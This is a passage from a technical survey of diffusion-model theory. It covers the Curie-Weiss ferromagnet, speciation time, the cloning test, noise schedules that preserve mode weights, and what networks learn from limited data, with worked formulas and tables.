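Strong directions also take less training. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025), a linear denoiser trained by gradient descent approaches its optimum along a direction of variance λ at a rate proportional to λ + σ². At the low noise levels that determine the final variance along that direction, the rate is close to λ, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. In photographs of faces, the strong directions are coarse shapes and the weak ones are fine texture. The rule held in fully connected networks, but convolutional networks, a common choice for images, learned many directions almost at once.

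Nonlinear networks also learn the covariance first. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a convolutional network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network denoised both equally well, so it was not yet using anything beyond the mean and covariance. Later, it denoised the images better than the Gaussian data.

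They also analyse a denoiser with a single nonlinear unit, trained on a new example at every step. It learns a direction of unusually large variance from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. To learn a direction that differs from the others only in its fourth-order statistics, it needs at least about d³ examples, or a million at d = 100. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, it can learn the second from order d examples. The d³ bound applies to this way of training, and another algorithm might need fewer examples.

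### Agreement between two models

When networks trained on separate halves of a dataset agree, many researchers take this as a sign of generalisation. Linear models trained this way also agree, because two large samples have nearly the same covariance. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) ask what such agreement establishes. Their data are Gaussian, with variance 1 + β along one hidden direction u and 1 along every direction orthogonal to u. Their model multiplies a standard Gaussian vector z by the square root of the sample covariance Ĉ. A linear diffusion model does the same if it adds no fresh noise during generation.

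Maillard and Goldt measure overlap as the absolute cosine of the angle between two vectors. With one training example, every sample is a multiple of that example, so the overlap is 1. As the number of examples n grows, a sample's largest overlap with any of them falls as √(2 log n/n), regardless of d, and is about 0.3 at n = 100. They call this memorisation, though in a looser sense than copying, since overlap ignores length and the samples are random mixtures of the examples.

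Agreement between two models takes about d examples. If both receive the same z, the overlap q of their samples is the square of the average of √λ̂, and it rises smoothly with n/d. The overlap Q of their leading eigenvectors behaves differently. It is zero until n/d reaches 1/β², and above that point

Q = (β² n/d − 1) / (β (1 + β n/d)).

The formulas give these values:

| n/d | Sample overlap q | Q for β = 0.25 | Q for β = 4 |
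|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

At n = 4d and β = 0.25, the two models produce almost the same samples, yet neither has found u, because one direction out of d has a negligible effect on q. Like q, Q compares the models only with each other. In this setting, however, a high Q indicates that both have found u, because their errors are independent and their leading eigenvectors can coincide only if both point along u.

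Maillard and Goldt prove upper and lower bounds on the KL divergence per coordinate in terms of q, so two models that agree closely must have most of the distribution right. To detect an error in a single direction, they use the maximum-sliced distance, which for Gaussians is half the largest error in variance along any direction. With enough data and β above 1, this distance shrinks in proportion to √(1 − Q) as Q approaches 1. For weaker hidden directions, errors in other directions are larger and determine the distance.

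For photographs, Q is high even with small training sets, because coarse patterns have so much variance that they are easy to find. The paper therefore splits each image into spatial frequencies, rescales each frequency to the same variance and compares the leading eigenvectors again. For photographs of celebrities, and for images generated by diffusion models trained on them, this overlap rose sharply as the training set grew. It stayed near zero for photographs with scrambled phases, because scrambling destroys the correlations between frequencies but preserves the strength of each frequency. Nobody knows the true leading direction for photographs, so here the overlap measures only how closely the eigenvectors agree with each other.

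When the data are not Gaussian, two models can also agree while the KL divergence is large. For example, if the data form several clusters and both models miss the same one, their samples can match closely even though both learned distributions are far from the true one.

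## The Curie-Weiss ferromagnet: how generation chooses between two states (2023)

Gaussian data form a single cluster, and a diffusion model with a linear score can generate only one. Biroli and Mézard therefore turned to the Curie-Weiss ferromagnet, whose configurations form two clusters at low temperature, usually of unequal weight. Its score has an explicit formula, so one can calculate when a sample settles into one of the clusters and what a model needs to reproduce their weights correctly.

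### The model and its two states

A data point is a list of d spins aᵢ, each +1 or −1, which stand for atomic magnets pointing up or down. Its probability is

P(a) = (1/Z) exp[(β/2d)(Σᵢ aᵢ)² + (h/d) Σᵢ aᵢ],

where Z is a normalising constant. Expanding the square gives a factor exp(β aᵢaⱼ/d) for every pair of spins. All pairs therefore interact with equal strength, and configurations whose spins agree are more probable. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and h/d is a weak magnetic field that favours up.

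The exponent depends on the configuration only through the magnetisation m, the average of the spins. About e^(dS(m)) configurations share the same m, with an entropy per spin of

S(m) = −((1 + m)/2) log((1 + m)/2) − ((1 − m)/2) log((1 − m)/2).

The probability of m is therefore proportional to exp(d[βm²/2 + S(m)] + hm). When d is large, nearly all of it lies where the square bracket is largest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives βm = ½ log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), which is the same as

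m = tanh(βm).

For β ≤ 1 the only solution is m = 0, and the magnet has no overall direction. For β > 1 the bracket has two equal maxima, at m* and −m*, where m* is the positive solution. Only the field distinguishes these two magnetised states. It multiplies their probabilities by e^(hm*) and e^(−hm*), so their weights are

W± = e^(±hm*) / (2 cosh(hm*)).

The field on each spin has to shrink as 1/d for both states to keep a appreciable weight. With a fixed field h on every spin, the ratio of the weights would be e^(2dhm*), so one state would have almost no weight when d is large.

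With β = 1.5, h = 0.5 and d = 10,000, the equation gives m* ≈ 0.859. About 93% of the spins point up in the positive state and about 7% in the negative one. The positive state has weight W₊ ≈ 0.70.

Biroli and Mézard simplify the model further by picking one of the two states with probability W₊ or W₋ and then drawing every spin independently with mean m* or −m*. The simplified model has the same weights and the same magnetisations when d is large, but the spins within a state are no longer correlated.

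### From 10,000 spins to one number

The score requires E[aᵢ | x], the average value of spin i given the noised configuration x. Every configuration has the same squared length d, so the Gaussian noise multiplies the probability of a by exp(e^(−t) x·a/Δ), apart from a constant. The noised sample thus acts on spin i like a magnetic field of strength e^(−t)xᵢ/Δ. In the positive state this field changes the mean of the spin from m* = tanh(βm*) to tanh(βm* + e^(−t)xᵢ/Δ). The probabilities of the two states given x are in the ratio W₊Q₊ : W₋Q₋, with

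Q± = Πⱼ [1 ± m* tanh(e^(−t)xⱼ/Δ)].

At large t the field on each spin is tiny, and the means within the states stay close to ±m*. But Q₊ and Q₋ are products of d factors, so many tiny fields together can still favour one state strongly. To leading order the ratio Q₊/Q₋ is exp(2m* e^(−t) Σⱼ xⱼ). Averaging m* and −m* with these probabilities, and setting Δ to 1, gives component i of the score:

−xᵢ + m* e^(−t) tanh[m*(h + e^(−t) Σⱼ xⱼ)].

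The second term is the same for all spins and depends on x only through the sum. Biroli and Mézard therefore follow the single variable µ = Σᵢ xᵢ/√d. Adding up the reverse step over all components gives

µ(t − dt) = µ(t) − (∂V/∂µ) dt + √(2 dt) z′,

V(µ, t) = µ²/2 − 2 log cosh[m*(h + √d e^(−t) µ)].

The variable µ moves downhill in the potential V while noise pushes it randomly. The same equation describes the reverse process for a single number whose clean value is either m*√d or −m*√d. For a magnet with 10,000 spins, this is the example of two training points on a line, with the points at about ±86 instead of ±1.

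Now write t = ½ log d + s, where s is a time offset and not the score. Then √d e^(−t) = e^(−s), and d drops out of the potential. Its shape changes as s falls:

- When s is large, V is a single well. Its centre lies at 2m* tanh(hm*) e^(−s), slightly on the side that the field favours. (The printed formula lacks the factor 2, which does not affect the scaling.)
- When s is well below zero, V is close to µ²/2 − 2m*e^(−s)|µ|, apart from a constant. It has two wells, at ±2m*e^(−s), and a barrier of about 2m*² d e^(−2t) between them.

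Without a field, the single well splits when m* e^(−s) exceeds 1/√2, which for β = 1.5 and d = 10,000 happens at t ≈ 4.80. With h = 0.5, only the positive well exists at first, and the negative one appears at t ≈ 4.49. Both times are near ½ log d ≈ 4.6. By t = 3 the barrier between the wells is about 35 high, in units where the noise has temperature 1, so a sample almost never crosses it.

### How the proportions arise

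At these noise levels µ is Gaussian with variance close to 1 around m*e^(−s) or −m*e^(−s), depending on the state. The probability that it is positive is therefore

R₊(s) = ½ [W₊ erfc(−m*e^(−s)/√2) + W₋ erfc(m*e^(−s)/√2)],

where erfc is the complementary error function. The ratio of the two states also gives the chance that a sample with a known µ will end in the positive state, 1/(1 + exp[−2m*(h + e^(−s)µ)]). The example has these values:

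| t | s | Probability that µ > 0 | Chance of the positive state if µ = 1 | Chance of the positive state if µ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 5.6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 3.6 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| 2.6 | −2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Generation starts from noise in which µ is equally likely to be positive or negative. At t = 6.6 the sign of µ still has little effect on the final state, and even a sample with µ = −1 is more likely to end in the positive state. At t = 3.6 the sign almost determines the final state. Between these times, the field term in the score turns the 50:50 split into a 70:30 split. If the score is wrong during this interval, the final proportions will be wrong, however accurate the score is later.

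The interval covers about two or three units of t for any d. The transition is therefore abrupt only relative to the length of the whole run, which must grow at least as fast as ½ log d. At d = 10,000, the interval takes up a large part of the run.

Biroli and Mézard also require that generation start at a time t when √d e^(−t) is much smaller than 1. Starting from pure noise at t = 4.6 would discard the bias toward the positive state that µ should already have, and only about 64% of the samples would end in that state instead of 70%. The spacing of the steps also matters. *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions* (2025) reports that a standard process fails to recover the relative weights of the two Curie-Weiss states unless the schedule stretches time appropriately.

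The argument carries over to other systems with a finite number of states. Let state α have weight w_α and a vector m_α of average spins. At large t, the part of the score that separates the states is then the gradient of

log Σ_α w_α exp(e^(−t) x·m_α).

Early in generation, x·m_α is of order √d for every state, as in the Curie-Weiss model, so the choice again happens near t = ½ log d. Biroli and Mézard take this as a sign that the result is fairly universal, though their paper has no experiments on real data.

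### How many examples the correct proportions require

Biroli and Mézard conclude that a diffusion model can generate typical configurations of both states as soon as n ≫ 1, but gets their weights right only if n ≫ d. Near the transition e^(−t) is about 1/√d, so the term that separates the states is of order 1/√d in each component of the score. They estimate the error of a learned score at about 1/√n, which is much smaller than this term only if n is much larger than d. With 10,000 spins, a few dozen examples would be enough to generate realistic configurations, but reproducing the 70:30 split would take far more than 10,000.

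The condition n ≫ 1 is plausible because a single example contains d spins. Its magnetisation gives m* to within about 0.005 at d = 10,000, so a few examples from each state are enough to estimate both magnetisations. However, unless the learner knows that all spins are alike, it has to estimate the mean of each spin separately, with an error of about 1/√n.

The condition n ≫ d is less well supported, because the paper does not specify which estimator has an error of 1/√n. The checks below, which are not in the paper, give different answers for different estimators.

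Only the error in the force on µ can change the weights. That force is twice the sum of the d components of the score, divided by √d. Its error is about 1/√n if the errors of the components are independent, because they largely cancel in the sum, but about √(d/n) if they all have the same sign. The force that decides between the two states is of order 1, so comparing the score component by component cannot show whether accurate weights require n ≫ 1 or n ≫ d examples.

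The exact empirical score is the clearest counterexample. A sampler that uses it and starts at a large enough t returns each training point with probability 1/n. The share of samples in the positive state then equals the share of training examples in that state, which differs from W₊ by about √(W₊W₋/n). At any d, this difference is 4.6 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.4 points for 1,000. Near the transition, the error of this score is only about 1/√(nd) per component, because the score multiplies the training points by e^(−t). The model only copies its training data, but its proportions are right even when n is much smaller than d.

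A learner that fits a full linear map needs n ≫ d if it sees each example with only one noise draw. Biroli and Mézard analyse this estimator for Gaussian data. To predict the force on µ, the learner has to predict the state, +1 or −1, from the d coordinates of x. The regression has d coefficients, each with an error of about 1/√n. Multiplied by the coordinates of a new sample and summed, these errors give a prediction error of about √(d/n). With d = 10,000 and n = 40,000, this is about 0.5, which is large enough to distort the weights. A linear score cannot form two wells, so this calculation estimates the error but does not describe a complete generator. A flexible network with an unconstrained connection between every pair of spins could have an error of similar size.

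Most of that error comes from the noise in the training inputs, not from having too few magnets. Training on each example with k different noise draws reduces the error to about √(d/(nk)) + 1/√n. Biroli and Mézard mention using several noisy trajectories per example but do not pursue it. Networks are usually trained with fresh noise on every pass through the data, so k is roughly the number of passes.

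| Estimator | Error in the force on µ | Condition for correct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact empirical score | 1/√n | n ≫ 1 |
| Full linear map, one noise draw per example | √(d/n) | n ≫ d |
| Full linear map, k noise draws per example | √(d/(nk)) + 1/√n | n ≫ 1 and nk ≫ d |

The condition n ≫ d thus applies to learners whose errors add up along the direction of the magnetisation. Counting how many of the n examples are magnetised upwards gives W₊ to within about 1/√n, so the condition is not a limit on what can be learned from the examples.

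In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) ask how large an error in the mixture weights can result from a given error in the score. Inside one of two distant clusters, the score of the clean data hardly depends on the weights, because the other cluster contributes almost nothing there. At intermediate noise, the clusters overlap and the score does depend on the weights. In the Curie-Weiss model, this happens in the interval around t = ½ log d, the only one in which h has much effect on the score.

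They define a sensitivity index, the smallest possible ratio of the squared score error, averaged over diffusion times, to the squared error in the weight. A large index means a model with an accurate score must also have accurate weights. For two Gaussian clusters with identity covariance, they prove a lower bound on the index that does not depend explicitly on d. In one numerical example with well-separated clusters, the squared error in the weight is at most a few times the averaged score error.

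For the magnet, the bound depends on the distance between the clusters, though not on the dimension itself. It contains the factor 1 − Φ(D e^(−t)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, D is the distance between the centres and t is the time at which generation starts. The Curie-Weiss states are D = 2m*√d ≈ 172 apart, so the bound is useful only if e^(−t) is at most about 1/√d. This matches Biroli and Mézard's requirement for the starting time.

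The theorem also shows why n ≫ d examples are enough for correct weights if the error in each of the d components is 1/√n. The squared errors then add up to d/n, which is small when n ≫ d. Fewer examples may also be enough, because this total includes errors at right angles to the magnetisation, which do not affect the weights.

In a test on real data, Dennehy and colleagues trained networks on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. The share of ones among the generated samples had a relative error of 1%. A noise schedule they designed to pass quickly through the sensitive interval raised that error to 31%, although the individual digits looked about as good as before.

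### Two points on a line

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, reached a similar picture from one-dimensional data with equally likely points at +1 and −1. They looked for fixed points, where the term that steers the reverse process vanishes. With θ = e^(−t), these satisfy

(1 + θ²) x = 2θ tanh(θx/(1 − θ²)).

For small θ the only solution is x = 0. When θ rises above √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.644, which corresponds to t falling below about 0.44, this solution becomes unstable and two stable ones appear. These move to +1 and −1 as t goes to zero. Raya and Ambrogioni point out that the equation for x strongly resembles the Curie-Weiss equation m = tanh(βm).

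The fixed-point equation and the Curie-Weiss equation are identical after a change of variable. Setting y = θx/(1 − θ²) in the first gives y = B tanh(y) with B = 2θ²/(1 − θ⁴), and setting y = βm in the second gives the same form with B = β. The potential V for the magnet also gives this equation if h = 0, with B = 2m*² d e^(−2t). In all three cases the single solution splits at B = 1. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) also derives a Curie-Weiss equation for a one-dimensional example, and notes that the critical time depends on the data only through their variance.

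The potential splits at t ≈ 0.44, before the density does at t ≈ 0.35, because the term that undoes the shrinkage pushes samples outwards. This makes the centre unstable while the density still peaks there.

Raya and Ambrogioni also looked for the transition in networks trained on five sets of images. They started generation from pure noise at later and later steps, out of a possible 1,000. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. The FID stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting step and then worsened sharply.

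This is weaker evidence for symmetry breaking than it may appear, since data of any kind look nearly Gaussian under enough noise. Raya and Ambrogioni tested for it more directly by reconstructing the potential of trained networks along curves between pairs of generated images. The potential changed from one well to two, but considerably later than the time at which the FID worsened. They suggest that real data undergo several splits, an early one that affects the whole distribution and later ones between individual images.

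Starting late is useful in practice because a sampler can skip the early phase and use its few steps on the critical one. It starts from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the noised data instead of from pure noise. With a 10-step sampler on 64 × 64 images of celebrities, this lowered the FID from 36.7 to 23.8. A different sampler, with 5 steps, had generated too many white faces compared with the training set, and the late start reduced this bias. The Curie-Weiss calculation suggests that the bias arises because steps that are too coarse during the transition can produce the wrong proportions even when each sample looks right.

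### Noise as temperature

*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) develops the analogy between noise variance and temperature, with the noised sample as an external magnetic field that acts on the possible clean data points. For simplicity the forward process adds noise without shrinking the data. For points at +1 and −1 and noise of variance T, the fixed points then obey

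m = tanh(m/T),

which is exactly the Curie-Weiss equation with temperature T. The transition is at T = 1. In the process with shrinkage, the noise variance equals the squared signal e^(−2t) at t ≈ 0.35, the time at which the density acquires two peaks.

The analogy lets us apply standard results on magnets. Just below the transition, the fixed points move away from zero in proportion to the square root of 1 − T. Above T = 1, the susceptibility, which is how far the fixed point moves per unit of a small push, equals 1/(T − 1). At T = 1.1 the fixed point therefore moves by ten times the size of the push, and the susceptibility diverges at T = 1. Ambrogioni conjectures that the diversity of generated samples depends on sampling this critical region properly.

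But the divergence concerns the fixed points, which one finds by ignoring the noise in the reverse process. The noised distribution itself changes smoothly, like the magnet's probabilities.

When the training data come from a Curie-Weiss ferromagnet, two quantities act as temperatures. The inverse temperature β of the data is fixed and determines whether two states exist. If they do, the noise variance, which falls during generation, determines when a sample settles into one of them. Ambrogioni shows that the noise changes only the strength of the field that the noised sample exerts on the spins, and leaves the interactions between spins unchanged. A Curie-Weiss model with β = 0.7 therefore has a single cluster at every noise level.

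Ambrogioni also argues that these transitions always belong to the mean-field class, even if the spins in the data interact only with their neighbours. This class describes magnets in which each spin responds only to the average of the others. The fixed-point equation is the one that infinitely many copies of the whole data point would satisfy if they all interacted with each other, so the average is over these copies and not over the spins of one configuration.

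### Flipping spins instead of adding Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise turns spins of ±1 into arbitrary real numbers. Discrete diffusion keeps them at ±1 and flips each one at random, independently of the others, until all configurations are equally likely.

Monthus (2024), in *Markov spin models for image generation*, solved this process for a Curie-Weiss model with fixed energy, where the magnetisation is exactly +m or −m with equal probability. The probability that one configuration turns into another in a given time depends only on how many of their spins agree, so the magnetisation alone is enough to describe both noising and generation. This holds for any number of spins and any noise level, whereas the reduction to µ holds only for large d and large t.

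Monthus also derives how probable unusual magnetisations are. At m = 0.859 and d = 10,000, only about one configuration in 10^1,900 has the required magnetisation, so generation must go from uniform noise to an extremely small part of the space. A real run starts from uniform noise rather than from the exactly noised data, so its output differs slightly from the target. The formulas give this difference for a run of any length.

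Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, include unequal weights. Their data come from two classes of independent spins with means m and −m, which is the same distribution as the simplified Curie-Weiss model. In each time step a spin flips with probability b/2, so a fraction (1 − b)^t of the signal remains after t steps. They expand the noised distribution in powers of this fraction, which is small near the transition. The result is again a model of interacting spins, with couplings that grow stronger as generation proceeds. It becomes critical at

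t = log Λ/(2b), with Λ = 4(d − 1) W₊W₋ m².

The calculation neglects the field that unequal weights produce, so the formula needs to be checked by simulation in that case. Takahashi and colleagues ran the exact reverse process with 10,000 spins, m = 0.8 and b = 0.0001. The formula predicts a split after about 43,800 noising steps for weights of 50:50 and 38,700 for 90:10. In both cases, the simulated runs divided into two groups close to the predicted time.

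In a more precise test, they calculated the probability that two runs that share a configuration at time t end in the same class. They plotted this probability against t divided by the predicted time, for several values of d. The curves became steeper as d grew and crossed close to the predicted time, at a probability of 0.770 for equal weights and 0.967 for 90:10. For equal weights, the one-variable formula for Gaussian noise gives about 0.775 at the corresponding point. So the choice between two states hardly depends on whether the noise is Gaussian or flips spins.

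The simplified model leaves out the correlations within each state, which also affect generation. Wainwright (2026), in *The information geometry of product-reference discrete diffusion*, studies samplers that update all the spins at once, each independently. These samplers are fast, but every step ignores some of the dependence between the spins. Wainwright defines a complexity density that shows at which noise levels the resulting error arises, and hence where the steps should be small.

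For the full Curie-Weiss model without a field, the density is low at β = 0.7, where the spins depend only weakly on each other. At β = 1.2 it has two peaks, which Wainwright attributes to the choice between the two states and to fluctuations within a state. At β = 1.6 it again has roughly one peak, because the fluctuations are now small and the choice dominates.

A standard calculation for the Curie-Weiss model is consistent with this reading. Within one state, interactions make the variance of the total magnetisation 1/(1 − β(1 − m*²)) times that of independent spins with the same mean. This factor is about 3.1 at β = 1.2 but only 1.5 at β = 1.6. Wainwright's paper also covers a "noisy repeated bit", in which every coordinate copies one hidden bit with some errors. This is the simplified Curie-Weiss model with equal weights, and its density has a single peak at low error rates. Biroli and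 Mézard's simplification therefore preserves the choice between the states but removes the second noise level at which a sampler for the full model needs small steps.

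## When a sample commits to a class, and in what proportions (2023 to 2026)

Photographs have no magnetisation and no known formula for their score, so the Curie-Weiss calculation cannot give the time at which a half-generated picture is bound to become a horse and not a car. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, proposed a criterion that requires only the covariance matrix of the data. They call the commitment to a class speciation, by analogy with evolution, and place it at the diffusion time t_S for which

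Λ e^(−2t_S) = 1,

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Equivalently, t_S = ½ log Λ.

### Two derivations of the speciation time

If the data fall into two very different classes of equal size, their greatest variance, Λ, is along the line through the two class averages. Noising turns the covariance matrix C into e^(−2t) C + Δ I, so along this line the data contribute a variance of Λ e^(−2t) and the noise contributes Δ. One can tell which class a noised sample came from while Λ e^(−2t) is much larger than Δ, but not once it is much smaller. Generation passes through the same distributions in reverse, so samples divide into classes around the time when the two variances are equal. If Λ is large, that time is also large, Δ is practically 1, and the condition becomes Λ e^(−2t) = 1.

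For two equal clusters with centres at v and −v and variance σ² in every direction, Λ = |v|² + σ². If every coordinate contributes to the separation, |v|² grows in proportion to d and t_S grows as ½ log d, as in the Curie-Weiss model. Without a field, the magnet with 10,000 spins and β = 1.5 has Λ ≈ 7,400, so t_S ≈ 4.45. Its potential splits slightly earlier in generation, at t ≈ 4.80, where 2Λ e^(−2t) = 1. Biroli and colleagues regard the constant in their criterion as a convention, since any other number of order one shifts t_S by a fixed amount that is negligible when log Λ is large.

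They also derive the criterion from the opposite end, by starting at pure noise and finding when its density stops having a single peak. With P₀ for the distribution of the clean data,

log P(x, t) = const − |x|²/2Δ + log ∫ P₀(a) exp[−e^(−2t)|a|²/2Δ + e^(−t) x·a/Δ] da.

At large t the factor e^(−t) is small, and one can expand the last term in powers of it. For data with mean zero, the terms up to second order in x give

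log P(x, t) ≈ const − (1/2Δ) xᵀ [I − (e^(−2t)/Δ) C] x.

The density falls away from the centre in every direction if the matrix in square brackets has only positive eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − Λ e^(−2t)/Δ, which reaches zero when Λ e^(−2t) = Δ. Below that time, the density rises from the centre along the leading direction and has a peak on either side. Physicists use the same kind of expansion, named after Landau, to find the temperature at which a magnet becomes magnetised. For two points at +1 and −1, where Λ = 1, the condition gives t ≈ 0.35, which is exactly when their noised density splits. The simplified form with Δ = 1 is inaccurate here because Λ is not large, and it gives t_S = 0.

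The expansion assumes that classes exist. Strictly, C should be the covariance of the data after reweighting by exp[−e^(−2t)|a|²/2Δ], which gives more weight to points near the origin. If all the data points have about the same length, as in two distant clusters, the reweighting hardly matters. For a single Gaussian with variance Λ along one direction, however, reweighting reduces that variance to Λ/(1 + Λ e^(−2t)/Δ), so the smallest eigenvalue stays positive at every t and the density keeps its single peak. The formula ½ log Λ still gives this Gaussian a speciation time, although it has no classes. One therefore has to know independently that the leading direction separates classes, which Biroli and colleagues assume.

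### The cloning test

To test the criterion, Biroli and colleagues ran the reverse process down to a time t, copied the partly generated sample and finished the two copies with independent noise. They measured the fraction of pairs, φ(t), that ended in the same class. This fraction is near 1/2 when t is far above t_S, because the copies' classes are still independent, and near 1 when t is far below t_S.

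For two equal Gaussian clusters, φ has a formula. Let y be the sample's coordinate along the line between the centres, and let G₊ and G₋ be the densities of y for the two clusters at time t. A sample at y ends in the positive cluster with probability q = G₊/(G₊ + G₋), so its two copies agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging over y gives

φ(t) = ½ ∫ (G₊² + G₋²)/(G₊ + G₋) dy.

When Λ is large, φ depends only on the difference t − t_S:

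| t − t_S | Probability that both copies end in the same class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.775 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.995 |

Simulations with 10,000 pairs of copies for each point followed the formula closely even in moderate dimensions.

For images, Biroli and colleagues took two classes from each of several standard datasets. They trained a U-Net with 25.7 million parameters, a convolutional network common in image generation, and classified the finished images with a separate network, a ResNet-18. The classifier's accuracy was at least 95% on LSUN and more than 99% on the other datasets.

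| Dataset | Classes | Training images n | Values per image d | Λ | Predicted t_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | Lesser pandas, seashores | 2,000 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | Handwritten 0 and 7 | 10,000 | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Lesser pandas, seashores | 2,000 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Horses, cars | 3,000 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
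| LSUN | Churches, conference rooms | 40,000 | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 |

In all five cases, φ was about one half at times well above the predicted time and 1 at times well below it. The eigenvalues also behave as the theory assumes. Λ is between 0.7% and 1.7% of the number of pixels in every collection, and it quadrupled for the ImageNet pictures when the number of pixels quadrupled.

The agreement in timing is looser than the decimals in the table suggest. Biroli and colleagues call the measured curves only "qualitatively analogous" to the Gaussian one. The equally defensible condition 2Λ e^(−2t) = 1 would raise every predicted time by 0.35, taking the small ImageNet pictures from 0.56 to 0.90. They also computed Λ from the first colour channel alone, though the networks used all three. Including the other two could raise t_S by up to 0.55 for the colour images but would not change it for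 MNIST. The comparison across datasets plots φ against the ratio t/t_S, whereas in the theory φ depends on the difference t − t_S, so the curves should not coincide exactly. The experiment is good evidence that trained networks commit to a class within a limited range of diffusion times, and that this range moves to larger t as Λ grows, but it does little to determine the constant in the formula for t_S.

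### Noise schedules and mode weights

A sampler can commit at the right time and still produce the classes in the wrong proportions. Biroli and colleagues suspect that regularisation, which helps to prevent copying by smoothing the learned score, could cause this around t_S while leaving the images realistic, but they did not test it. In *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions*, Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues (2025) prove for two Gaussian clusters with weights W₊ and W₋ that steps that are too coarse around t_S distort the proportions even with an exact score.

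They describe generation by a fraction r that rises from 0 (noise) to 1 (data):

x = c(1 − r) z + r a.

A deterministic equation moves the sample as r increases, and the constant c sets the strength of the initial noise. Practitioners call the process variance-preserving when c = 1, which makes the noise comparable to one coordinate of the data, and variance-exploding when c = √d, which makes it comparable to the distance between whole data points. The cluster centres v and −v have length √d, so the classes separate when r√d is about as large as c(1 − r). The spread within a cluster forms when rσ is about as large as c(1 − r).

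| | Variance-preserving (c = 1) | Variance-exploding (c = √d) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes separate | near r = 1/√d | near r = 1/2 |
| Spread within a cluster forms | at intermediate r | when 1 − r is about σ/√d |
| Few uniform steps, large d | correct spread, wrong weights | correct weights, no spread |

In the variance-preserving process with d = 10,000, weights of 70:30 and 20 equal steps, the classes separate near r = 0.01, but the first step goes from r = 0 to 0.05. At r = 0 the sample is pure noise, so the best guess of the clean data point is the overall average, (W₊ − W₋)v = 0.4v, for every sample. The first step therefore shifts every sample by 0.02v towards the positive centre, while the random starting positions have a spread of only about 0.01 in the same units. After this step about 98% of the samples are on the positive side, and they stay there. As d tends to infinity with a fixed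 number of steps, all samples end in the heavier cluster, unless the weights are equal, in which case symmetry keeps the proportions correct.

In the variance-exploding process, the classes separate halfway through the run at any d, and 20 steps are enough for good class proportions. But the spread within each cluster forms in the last 1% of the run, inside the final step, which moves each sample almost onto the centre of its cluster. With σ = 1, the generated clusters have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which falls to zero as d grows.

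Aranguri and colleagues fix both processes by spacing the steps unevenly, which they call dilating time. For the variance-preserving process, half of the steps cover r from 0 to κ/√d, where κ is a constant, and the other half cover the rest. For the variance-exploding process, the fine steps cover the last κ/√d instead. They prove that this makes the weights and the spread correct in the limit of large d, with a number of steps that does not depend on d. Uniform steps achieve the same only if their number grows as √d. κ need not be large, since at κ = 3 only about 0.1% of the samples in the variance-preserving process are on the wrong side of zero when the coarse steps begin.

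The same schedules work for the simplified Curie-Weiss model. While samples are committing to a cluster, the equations for spins and for Gaussian data differ only by a factor for the magnetisation. Afterwards, the spin coordinates move towards ±1, while the Gaussian coordinates spread out around the cluster's centre. In a simulation with a million dimensions and 100 steps (a tenth of √d), every run committed to a cluster in the first half and stayed in it.

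These theorems assume an exact score and a known speciation time. For real data, one would have to estimate that time from Λ or by cloning. Common practice already follows part of this approach, since the standard schedule from 2020 also takes finer steps near pure noise.

Aranguri and colleagues looked for the same opposition in two published models of celebrity faces, generating 7,500 images for each number of steps. One neural network estimated the race of each generated person, to measure proportions, and another checked whether the image contained a recognisable face. More steps brought the variance-preserving model closer to the racial proportions of the training set but did not produce more recognisable faces. With the variance-exploding model, more steps produced more recognisable faces but did not bring the proportions closer to those of the training set. These results fit the theory,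 but the two models also use different network architectures, so the schedule may not be the only cause.

### What small networks learn from few examples

All of this leaves open whether a network can learn the score from a limited number of examples. Cui, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Learning a Flow-based Generative Model from Limited Sample Complexity*, solved a case in which one can follow both the training and the generation exactly. The data are two equal Gaussian clusters with centres at ±v and |v|² = d. The network estimates the clean data point as

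f(x) = b x + w φ(w·x),

where φ is now an S-shaped function such as tanh. The term b x is a skip connection, which passes a multiple of the input straight to the output. A separate network of this form handles each noise level, and each example comes with one noise draw.

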